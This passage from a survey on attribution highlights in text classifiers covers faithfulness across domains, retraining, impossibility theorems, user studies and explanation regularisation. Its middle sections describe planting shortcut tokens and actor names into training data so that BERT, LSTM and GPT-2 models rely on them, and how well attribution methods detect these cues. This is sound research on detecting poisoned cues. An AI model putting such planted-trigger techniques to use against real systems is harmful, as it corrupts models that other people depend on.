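The experiment also measured how well scaled attention highlights agree between models trained on the same data, a figure missing from the comparison of models trained on different domains. Among four ordinary models with different starting weights, the highlights had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36, so they shared about 53 percent of their tokens. Robustness training raised the shared portion to about 66 percent.

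Chance-corrected agreement between the ordinary models is about 0.37. In the data of Chrysostomou and Aletras, agreement is lower in ten of the twelve comparisons between domains, ranging from 0.09 to 0.28. This suggests that training on another domain changes scaled attention highlights. But the four models trained on the same data already disagree so much that the random seed could account for more than two thirds of the disagreement between domains. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different highlight lengths.

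### Old explanations for retrained models

Organisations often retrain a model as new data arrives, and earlier explanations may no longer apply. Ozechi (2026) tested this in fraud detection in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*. The data are tables of card transactions with 376 features, so the results only suggest what might happen with highlights in text.

The detector was an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random. Unusual transactions take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher anomaly scores. The explanation method assigns importance to the features used in those splits. Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 60 percent of the transactions and divided the rest into four successive periods. More than half of the features had a significantly different distribution in each later period, but the features' relationship to fraud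 did not detectably change.

To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five most important features of a transaction with typical values and recorded the relative change in its anomaly score. For the original forest, the average change fell by 9 percent over the four periods, from 0.0349 to 0.0317. The forest's F1 score for detecting fraud also fell over the same time, from 0.27 to 0.20.

Ozechi then trained new forests on all the data up to the end of each period and tested the original forest's explanations on them. Replacing the features that the old explanations ranked highest changed the new forests' scores 72 to 77 percent as much as replacing the features from the new forests' own explanations, and 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random features. The gap between old and new explanations did not grow over time. He recommends generating new explanations after each update if the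 explanations have to describe the current model accurately.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from changes in the data. Each new forest's training data included all of the original forest's transactions, which probably made the old explanations more relevant than they would be after training on entirely new data. But isolation forests are built randomly, so even two trained on the same transactions would have somewhat different explanations. Ozechi doesn't report a comparison of two such forests. Since the gap stayed about the same as the data changed, retraining itself may have caused much of it.

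The same kind of test would add to the comparison between review domains. Researchers could delete the instrument model's highlight from a review, measure how much the pantry model's confidence drops, and compare that with the drop from deleting the pantry model's own highlight. This would show whether the words highlighted for one model also affect the other's confidence, while token agreement shows only whether the two models highlight the same words.

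## Whether highlights reveal the words a model used

When a classifier labels a film review negative and the highlight marks "horror", a reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning in this example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Local dependence | The model's output for this review depends on "horror" | Changing the word in this review changes the output |
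| General reliance | The model uses "horror" to label reviews in general | The same change shifts the output in many reviews |
| Good evidence | "Horror" is a sign that a review is negative | Knowledge of reviews and their correct labels, whatever the model does |

Faithfulness concerns only local dependence. When people call a highlight plausible, they are usually judging whether the words are good evidence.

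One of these claims can be true while another is false. The abuse classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets seems to have relied on words like "football", which are poor evidence of abuse. "Delicious" is good evidence that a grocery review is positive, even if a model trained on instrument reviews gives it no weight. And a model that relies on "horror" in lukewarm reviews may make the same prediction without it when a review also contains "dreadful" and "unwatchable".

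### Shortcuts planted in text

To know in advance which words a faithful highlight should contain, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with Treebank sentences, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the real texts and built three kinds of shortcut from them:

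- Single token: one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both label tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The researchers made new examples by inserting the tokens at random positions in real texts and setting the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20 percent larger. Models trained on the enlarged sets correctly labelled at least 99.7 percent of unseen texts with planted tokens. Models trained on only the original texts scored 50 percent on the same texts, so the models trained on the enlarged sets must have been using the planted tokens.

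A good attribution method should then rank those tokens first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top one for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the others. Each figure is the average of the published scores over the three datasets. "Gradient length" is the length of the vector $\partial p / \partial x_i$, without multiplying by the embedding.

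| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word reference | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 shortened texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

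A random choice would find a single planted token about 5 percent of the time in a 20-token sentence, so all these methods beat chance. But no method works best for both types of network, and a method that does well on the single-token shortcut may not do well on the others. For the LSTM, gradient length finds about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. On the Wikipedia comments, it tends to rank one of the two tokens near the top and the other much lower.

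Small details of a method also affect its score. If the gradient's coordinates are averaged instead of combined into a length, positive and negative values cancel out, and BERT's score on the single-token shortcut falls from 0.99 to 0.41.

In Chrysostomou and Aletras's comparison between review domains, input times gradient and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gave the highest agreement. In this test on BERT, both methods miss more than half of the planted tokens. Two models' highlights can therefore be similar and still leave out the word that determined the label. The test did not include scaled attention, the method used for the four printed examples from Chrysostomou and Aletras's study.

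Gradient length did very well on BERT, although Zafar, Donini and colleagues found that plain gradients gave equally similar highlights whether or not a model's top layers were trained. The two results may be compatible, because a planted token determines the label on its own, while the evidence in ordinary reviews is spread over many words. A method that finds a planted token could still rank ordinary words poorly. Bastings and colleagues used a single training run for each model, so their scores don't show how much results vary between seeds.

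Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic cue. They inserted one actor's name into some positive short extracts from IMDB reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the extracts. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews with different names when 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name.

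| Reviews | Actor linked to positive | Original actor | Actor linked to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

This is strong evidence of general reliance on the name, because only the name differs within each row. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review where the name was misleading. When 0.1 percent contained one and it matched the label only 80 percent of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where the name was misleading.

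Eshuijs and colleagues tested explanation methods by scoring the name in 1,000 positive reviews, once with the name of the actor linked to negative reviews and once with a random name. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Their method finds the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces the heads' effect back to individual tokens. When the researchers switched off those heads, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which supports the view that the heads carry much of the shortcut's effect.

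Tracing the effect back to a token can still mislead. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so information from a whole sentence may collect at its full stop. The method would then highlight the full stop, even though the model had used the words before it.

More recently, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that use both images and text. Its method divides importance among the image, the text and their interaction, and flags inputs where the split is unusual. It flagged 73.8 percent of the cases with a text shortcut, all the cases with an image shortcut and none of the cases without a shortcut. Each group had at most 15 inputs, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above zero. The method also compares inputs with a reference population, which a reader looking at one highlight doesn't have.

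### False alarms and unknown shortcuts

A fair test checks both that a method highlights planted tokens the model uses and that it does not highlight those the model ignores. A method that always highlights unusual tokens would pass the first check but fail the second by raising false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured such false alarms on images. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it changed more than 85 percent of predictions of other labels to the label linked to the cue. They compared these models with normal ones, for which the figure was below 10 percent.

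The table shows how closely the integrated gradients explanations matched an ideal explanation that marks only the tag, which was present in every image. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

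For the dog photographs, the explanations matched the tag almost as closely when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. With plain gradients, the match was slightly closer for the model that ignored the tag (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the model relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

A user often doesn't know which shortcut to look for and may only have inputs without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared explanations from the two kinds of model on images without the cue. For plain gradients and integrated gradients, the similarity for the tag models was between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that the explanations don't reveal an unknown tag, but these scores indicate only weak similarity on their own scale. The better reason for their conclusion is that an explanation can't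 highlight a tag that isn't in the image. They also didn't compare two normal models with different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the tag.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. For the model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw attribution maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median rating was 2 only among people who had been warned and saw an explanation based on named concepts.

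*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The result for images can't be applied directly to text. A reader can notice an odd word in a highlight more easily than a slight blur in an image, but a shortcut like "horror" doesn't look odd in a film review.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

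Tests with planted shortcuts show how methods perform on particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the reference. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

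The main theorem is about what the score of a feature reveals about the model's behaviour when that feature changes slightly. For example, the output might rise, fall or stay the same. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one. The same argument works for a feature with many separate values.
2. The reference includes values outside the range of small changes under study.
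3. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a model depends on only one feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, and its output is 0.9 for the input and 0.4 for the reference. Completeness and linearity fix the feature's score at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The score depends only on these two outputs, so it is the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat around 1. Changing the output at 0 to 0.9 would lower the score to zero without affecting the model's behaviour around 1.

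Now suppose someone uses the score to guess whether the output is rising or falling. If the guess is right with a probability of at least $s$ for every rising model and at least $t$ for every falling model, the theorem implies that

$$s + t \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves this limit, with $s = t = 0.5$. The score therefore offers no guaranteed advantage over a random guess.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative for the models that training usually produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested such models separately. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or whether it was sensitive to a feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,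 but no method did so on the images. None of the experiments used text.

The theorem doesn't fit text well because, although embeddings are continuous, a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. People who read highlights are more likely to ask what would happen without the word, and a word is either present or absent. The theorem doesn't cover removing a word, but simple examples show that a score can still be wrong about the effect.

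Suppose a classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "work great", "sound good" or both, and 0.50 otherwise. In "Work great and sound good", the Shapley value of each phrase is the average of 0.45 and 0, or 0.225. Yet deleting either phrase alone leaves the probability at 0.95.

A word can also have a Shapley value of zero even though deleting it changes the prediction, because the Shapley value averages the word's effect over many partial texts. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.50 for "not", 0.70 for "funny" and 0.30 for "not funny". "Funny" adds 0.20 when it comes first and subtracts 0.20 when it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is zero. But deleting it from "not funny" raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.50.

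Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs to answer it. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. In their simplest case, a test with $n$ random values detects such a change with a probability of at least

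$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never reports a change that isn't there. If the fraction is 0.2, ten runs of the model detect the change 89 percent of the time. The cost grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, their example needs about 20,000 runs. Checking one highlighted word is much cheaper.

### What people conclude from highlights

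A highlight can still be useful if it leads people to the right decision about a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their classifier for newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, which relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". They trained a second version after manually removing many words that were unlikely to be useful in other texts. To test how well both versions worked outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

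| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Someone who looked only at the newsgroup accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. The researchers tested LIME and a simpler method, each with two ways of selecting the messages, and had 100 users for each combination. Users were good at identifying the better classifier in all four combinations, and did best with LIME and messages selected to cover many important words.

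In another experiment, users marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this improved its accuracy on the web pages. Users who saw the better selection of messages removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of these users agreed on 174 of the words.

Both experiments depended on shortcuts that look wrong, such as "Posting", which obviously has nothing to do with atheism. Users were therefore judging whether the highlighted words were good evidence, which they could do without knowing anything about the model. This approach would probably miss a shortcut that looks reasonable, such as "horror" in a negative review, and it could lead users to remove an unfamiliar word that actually predicts the label.

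A smaller test involved 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Ten students trusted it after seeing ten predictions, including two mistakes, but only three still did after seeing explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No separate group looked at the same pictures a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway.

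Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (*FIND*, 2020) asked people to judge what a classifier had learned from all its training texts, which is closer to testing what it relies on in general. Their networks reduced each text to 30 numbers, or features, before predicting a label. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten online workers saw each cloud and chose the label it fitted, or neither. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the final layer.

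For the newsgroup task, this removed about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the phrases that had pointed to atheism were people's names. In a model trained on clothing reviews, workers switched off six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews. This slightly improved the average result on music, mixed product and restaurant reviews.

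Human judgement was less reliable when a feature combined a shortcut with genuine evidence. In a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, switching off the features that workers rejected increased gender bias. The workers had kept features for phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which contain both an insult and a reference to women. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one person remove every feature that involved gender. This reduced bias on most measures, but lowered macro F1 by 4 percent on the tweets and 1 percent on another abuse dataset.

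People may also find explanations more useful than they are. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, with familiar and unfamiliar input. Letting people interact with the explanations made the AI's help seem more useful, but improved their decisions only slightly and may have reinforced their biases. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether highlights help, especially on text from a new domain.

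### Checking one highlighted word

A direct check of a highlighted word combines several of these tests. In an invented example, a film classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.91 for "A horror film with a slow middle and a weak ending", and the two-word highlight is "horror" and "weak".

The experimenter first trains ten models on film reviews with different seeds, and "horror" is in the highlight for eight of them. Two of the 11 words picked at random would include it about twice in ten attempts, and it is in the highlight for three of ten models trained on shuffled labels. The word's high rank is therefore stable and depends on learning the task, but this doesn't yet show that any model's output depends on the word. If "horror" had been in the highlight for only two of the ten models, those two highlights could still be faithful, but they would be weak evidence of what models generally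 learn from film reviews.

The next step is to replace "horror" with other genres, which fit the sentence just as well. Deleting the word would also leave a natural sentence here, but deletions often don't. Several replacements are needed because a single one, such as "dance", might have its own effect on the output. With "crime", "war", "spy" and "dance", the probability of "negative" is 0.85, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.81. The average is 0.84, a fall of 0.07. Replacing "middle" with similar neutral words changes the output by only 0.01, so the larger fall isn't just the effect of editing the sentence. The output therefore depends locally on "horror", relative to the chosen alternatives.

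If the output hadn't changed, the model might still use "horror" elsewhere, since "slow" and "weak" could be enough for the label here. An effect can also be hard to see when the probability is close to 1. The log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, fall by about 0.7 both when the probability drops from 0.91 to 0.84 and when it drops from 0.99 to 0.98, so the change in log-odds is worth measuring as well.

To test general reliance, the experimenter makes the same replacements in 500 reviews that mention "horror". With $N$ reviews and $M$ alternatives for each, the average effect is

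$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[p(x_j) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p\big(x_j^{(m)}\big)\right]$$

where $p$ is now the probability of "negative" and $x_j^{(m)}$ is review $j$ with alternative $m$. An average of 0.06 would show that the model generally treats "horror" as a negative sign. An average near zero would be ambiguous, because the word might raise the probability in some reviews and lower it in others. The experimenter should therefore look at the individual changes too. Putting "horror" into reviews of other genres would show whether the effect extends beyond texts that already contain the word.

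Accuracy shows whether this reliance matters. Suppose the model gets these percentages of the reviews right:

| Reviews that mention "horror" | Original text | Genre replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 93 | 89 |
| Positive | 81 | 88 |

The word "horror" raises the model's accuracy by 4 points on negative horror reviews and lowers it by 7 points on positive ones, so its overall effect depends on the mix of reviews. If 80 percent are negative, as they might be in the training data, accuracy is 90.6 percent with the word and 88.8 percent without it. In a collection where 80 percent are positive, accuracy is 83.4 percent with the word and 88.2 percent without it.

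Measuring the effect of "horror" requires comparing two versions of the same reviews. The difference between 93 and 81 percent doesn't isolate that effect, because positive reviews of horror films may be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, they might use "terrifying" as praise.

These results don't show whether "horror" is good evidence. It isn't by the causal criterion of Kaushik and colleagues, because changing the genre wouldn't change what the reviewer thought of the film. But if horror films received worse reviews everywhere, the word would still help predict the label in new collections. Checking this requires labelled reviews from other sources, and someone has to decide whether a classifier should use genre at all.

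The replacement test can also explain why models trained on different domains highlight different words. Suppose restaurant models usually highlight "slow" and "weak" in the same sentence. If replacing "horror" lowers the probability of "negative" by an average of 0.07 for the film models and 0.01 for the restaurant models, the two groups use the word differently. If the probability falls by 0.07 for both groups, the difference in highlights must come from the attribution method or from the scores of the other words.

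## Training classifiers to highlight the words people choose

Someone who finds that a film classifier relies on "horror" might want to retrain it to rely on words such as "weak" instead. Explanation regularisation attempts this by having people mark the words that justify the label in each training text, then penalising the model during training when its attribution scores don't match the marks.

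The method should help on text from a new domain if changing a model's highlights also changes what its predictions depend on, and if dependence on the words people marked carries over to new domains better than dependence on other words.

### The penalty

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compare many versions of the method, which all work in the same basic way:

1. People mark the evidence in the training texts. Each token gets a value $e_i$, which is 1 if it is marked and 0 if it isn't.
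2. During training, the model predicts a label and an attribution method gives each token a score $a_i$.
3. A mismatch function compares the scores with the marks, for example by averaging the absolute differences.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the mismatch:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i - e_i|$$

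Training requires computing the attribution scores and their gradients for every example, so researchers usually choose a fast attribution method such as attention or input times gradient. Once trained, the model can classify new text without human highlights.

Suppose an annotator marks only "great" in "Spielberg made a great film". The table gives invented scores for two possible models.

| Model | Spielberg | made | a | great | film | Mismatch | Probability of "positive" |
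|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 0.105 for model A and 0.163 for model B. With $\lambda = 1$, the total losses are 0.385 and 0.243, so training favours B even though it assigns the correct label a lower probability. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 0.133 and 0.171, so training favours A. The loss does not measure whether replacing "Spielberg" would change the prediction.

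### Gains on unseen datasets

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a BERT-like model that can process long texts, on Treebank sentences. They tested it on Treebank sentences and on three other sets of reviews. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three seeds, and mismatch, measured as the mean absolute difference.

| Penalty on | Treebank | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
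| Nothing | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Input times gradient, marks from word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

The penalty made little difference to accuracy on the Treebank but raised it on all three unseen datasets. For the last row, the researchers used general lists of sentiment words instead of marks for individual sentences, and the lists worked about as well.

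Other versions did worse. When the mismatch function required only that marked tokens outscore unmarked ones, the model trained with input times gradient scored 84.5 on long film reviews, below the model with no penalty. The size of the gains is also uncertain. Without a penalty, accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs, so one poor run could account for much of the difference.

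More marks didn't consistently help more, although they should if the marks teach a model which words to use. Joshi and colleagues also marked only some of the training sentences, choosing those where the most important tokens had the lowest scores. On long film reviews, accuracy was 96.5 with 5 percent of the sentences marked, 95.3 with 15 percent and 93.5 with 50 percent. When they chose the 15 percent at random, accuracy was 86.2.

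### Scores from other attribution methods

A penalty on attention will change attention. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) asked whether other attribution methods also show a shift towards the marked words. They too trained BigBird on the Treebank, with words marked by a heuristic, but used 15 seeds.

They applied the penalty to one of three methods: attention in the top layer, input times gradient, or attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They then scored the tokens with all three, and with two methods not used in training, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI estimates how much each token's vector contributes to each layer's output and combines these estimates across layers. DecompX splits every vector into parts that come from different input tokens and follows those parts through the network. On the unpenalised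 model, ALTI and DecompX had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

With the usual penalty, training can lower the classification loss by letting the match get worse. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also tested a strict version, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the mismatch close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the mismatch alone.

The table shows how well each method's scores separate marked from unmarked tokens in Treebank sentences. A value of 100 means every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one, and 50 is chance level.

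| Penalty | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Usual, on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Usual, on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Usual, on input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Strict, on attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Strict, on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
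| Strict, on input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

The usual penalty on attention more than doubles the figure for attention but barely changes the figures for the other methods, apart from a small rise for ALTI. The usual penalty on rollout or input times gradient hardly changes the figure even for the method it targets. Only the strict penalties on these two methods shift the scores of every method towards the marked words.

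A comparison of token rankings on 50 Yelp reviews, with a control for the random seed, gives the same result. Two unpenalised models with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.64 for attention, 0.75 for ALTI and 0.69 for DecompX. The correlations between an unpenalised model and one with the usual penalty on attention were 0.28, 0.73 and 0.69. By ALTI and DecompX, the penalty changed the model no more than a new seed would. With the strict penalty on rollout, the ALTI and DecompX correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.28.

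### How a model can satisfy the penalty

A classifier of this type predicts the label from a single vector in the top layer. The attention scores show how much that vector takes from each token's position. But lower layers have already mixed information from other words into the vector at each position.

In a simplified network, suppose a lower layer builds the vector at "great" from two thirds of the vector for "Spielberg" and one third of its own. The top layer then takes everything from the position of "great". If $s$ and $g$ are what the two words contribute, the output is

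$$\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}g$$

Top-layer attention gives "great" a score of 1 and "Spielberg" a score of 0, which matches the annotator's mark exactly. But the output depends twice as much on "Spielberg" as on "great". Rollout would show this because it multiplies the weights along the path, which gives "Spielberg" two thirds of the importance.

The scores for individual layers suggest that something similar happens in practice. With the usual penalty on attention, the separation of marked from unmarked tokens rises from 36 to 79 in the top layer, but only from 37 to 45 in the layer below, and stays at 37 in the bottom layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can satisfy the penalty while still using unmarked words in the lower layers. This is harder when the penalty is on a method that covers the whole network.

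### Better transfer without a shift

If greater reliance on marked words caused the gains on new datasets, the models with the clearest shift toward those words should gain the most. The table shows macro F1 for the same models.

| Penalty | Treebank | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon film and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Usual, on attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
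| Usual, on rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Usual, on input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Strict, on attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Strict, on rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict, on input times gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The results show the opposite. The usual penalties improve transfer slightly without clearly changing what the model relies on, while the two strict penalties that do change this make the model worse on every dataset. In their summary, the researchers also credit the strict penalty on attention with better transfer, but its averages are below the unpenalised model's on three of the four unseen datasets.

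With 15 seeds, the gains are much smaller than those Joshi and colleagues found. The usual penalty on attention adds 2.1 points on long film reviews, compared with 6.3 in the earlier study, and 0.7 on Yelp, compared with 2.7. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the average gain comes largely from fewer runs that transfer badly. A penalty could have this effect by making training more stable, whichever words it favours. Training with the same number of randomly marked tokens would test this, since any gain that remained could not come from the annotators' choices.

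Ferreira and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's F1 on a new dataset and its plausibility, meaning how well its scores matched people's marks. This held whether they measured plausibility on the Treebank or on the new dataset.

The drops in performance under the strict penalties are harder to interpret. With input times gradient, only about one run in three reached a low value for both training losses, so unstable training may explain part of the drop. With rollout, F1 falls by 3.3 points on the Treebank but by only 1.5 to 2.5 points elsewhere. Reliance on marked words may therefore have made the model less specific to its domain but also a worse classifier overall.

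One possible reason for the poorer classification is that people don't mark every word a classifier needs. Few annotators would mark "while" in "a good while", although a model can use it to avoid treating "good" as praise. A strict penalty discourages the model from using such words.

The study uses attribution scores to infer which words the models rely on, and these scores can be wrong. A more direct test would be to replace unmarked words, such as actors' names, and compare the effect on penalised and unpenalised models. The study also covers only sentiment and a single pretrained model.

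### Marks that change what the model uses

The best case for training on marked words comes from methods that don't allow the model to satisfy the marks superficially. Katakkar and colleagues tested one of these on a linear classifier, where a word's weight is both its importance score and its actual effect. They trained it on 1,200 film reviews with marked passages. Let $x$ be the word counts of a review, $v$ the counts after deleting some of the marked passages, and $y$ the label, written as 1 or −1. Besides the usual objective, training tries to satisfy

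$$y\, w \cdot (x - v) \ge 1$$

and penalises violations. Since $x - v$ contains only the deleted passages, the marked words have to favour the correct label on their own. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 79.1 on reviews from the same source, from 50.9 to 68.7 on Amazon reviews and from 55.7 to 74.8 on Yelp. The unmodified classifier was close to guessing on the new datasets, so there was plenty of room to improve.

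They also trained BERT and ELECTRA, another pretrained model, in two ways. In the tagging version, a model predicts both the label and the words people would mark. The extraction version uses FRESH, the select-then-predict method, but also trains the selector on the human marks.

| Test texts | BERT, labels only | BERT, tagging | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, tagging | ELECTRA, extraction |
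|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Treebank | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

The largest gains come from extraction, where the classifier can't use any word outside the selection. With tagging, a model can learn to recognise marked words without using them to predict the label. But extraction also lowers accuracy on tweets for both models. Its gains may have another cause, because the classifier is trained on extracts rather than complete film reviews, which could make it less sensitive to differences in length and style between datasets. The linear classifier was also trained on extra short passages.

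The benefit may be limited to tasks where the evidence is in particular words. Katakkar and colleagues found no consistent gain on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ELECTRA usually did worse. In that dataset, annotators marked almost 80 percent of the distinct words at least once, compared with 21 percent in the film reviews. However, Joshi and colleagues found gains on a similar task. With a penalty on input-times-gradient scores, F1 on an unseen dataset rose from 46.2 to 54.2, so the method and the data may matter too.

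### Training without human marks

The robustness training by Li and colleagues uses the model's own integrated gradients scores instead of human marks. It masks the tokens with the lowest scores and trains the model's attention to match the scores on both the masked and the complete text. This usually raised the comprehensiveness of scaled attention in new domains too, for example from 0.34 to 0.74 for the Yelp model on IMDB reviews.

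On complete texts from new domains, the new models had a lower macro F1 in nine of the twelve pairs of review domains, and the average fell by 0.6 points. But the highlights became more useful as extracts. FRESH classifiers trained on the scaled attention highlights scored higher in ten of the twelve pairs, and the score for the Yelp-to-Treebank pair rose from 59.3 to 82.0. Training can therefore concentrate useful evidence in the highlights without improving the full-text model on a new domain.

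Choosing better marks might still improve explanation regularisation, but preferring marked words that are sufficient for the label may not help. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared the sufficiency of human-marked words with the effect of training a model's attention on them. Highly informative marks were not likely to help a model classify a text correctly, and sufficiency appeared to be unrelated to how well a model could learn to identify the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues suggest letting the model learn which marks to use and applying the penalty only to selected layers and attention heads.
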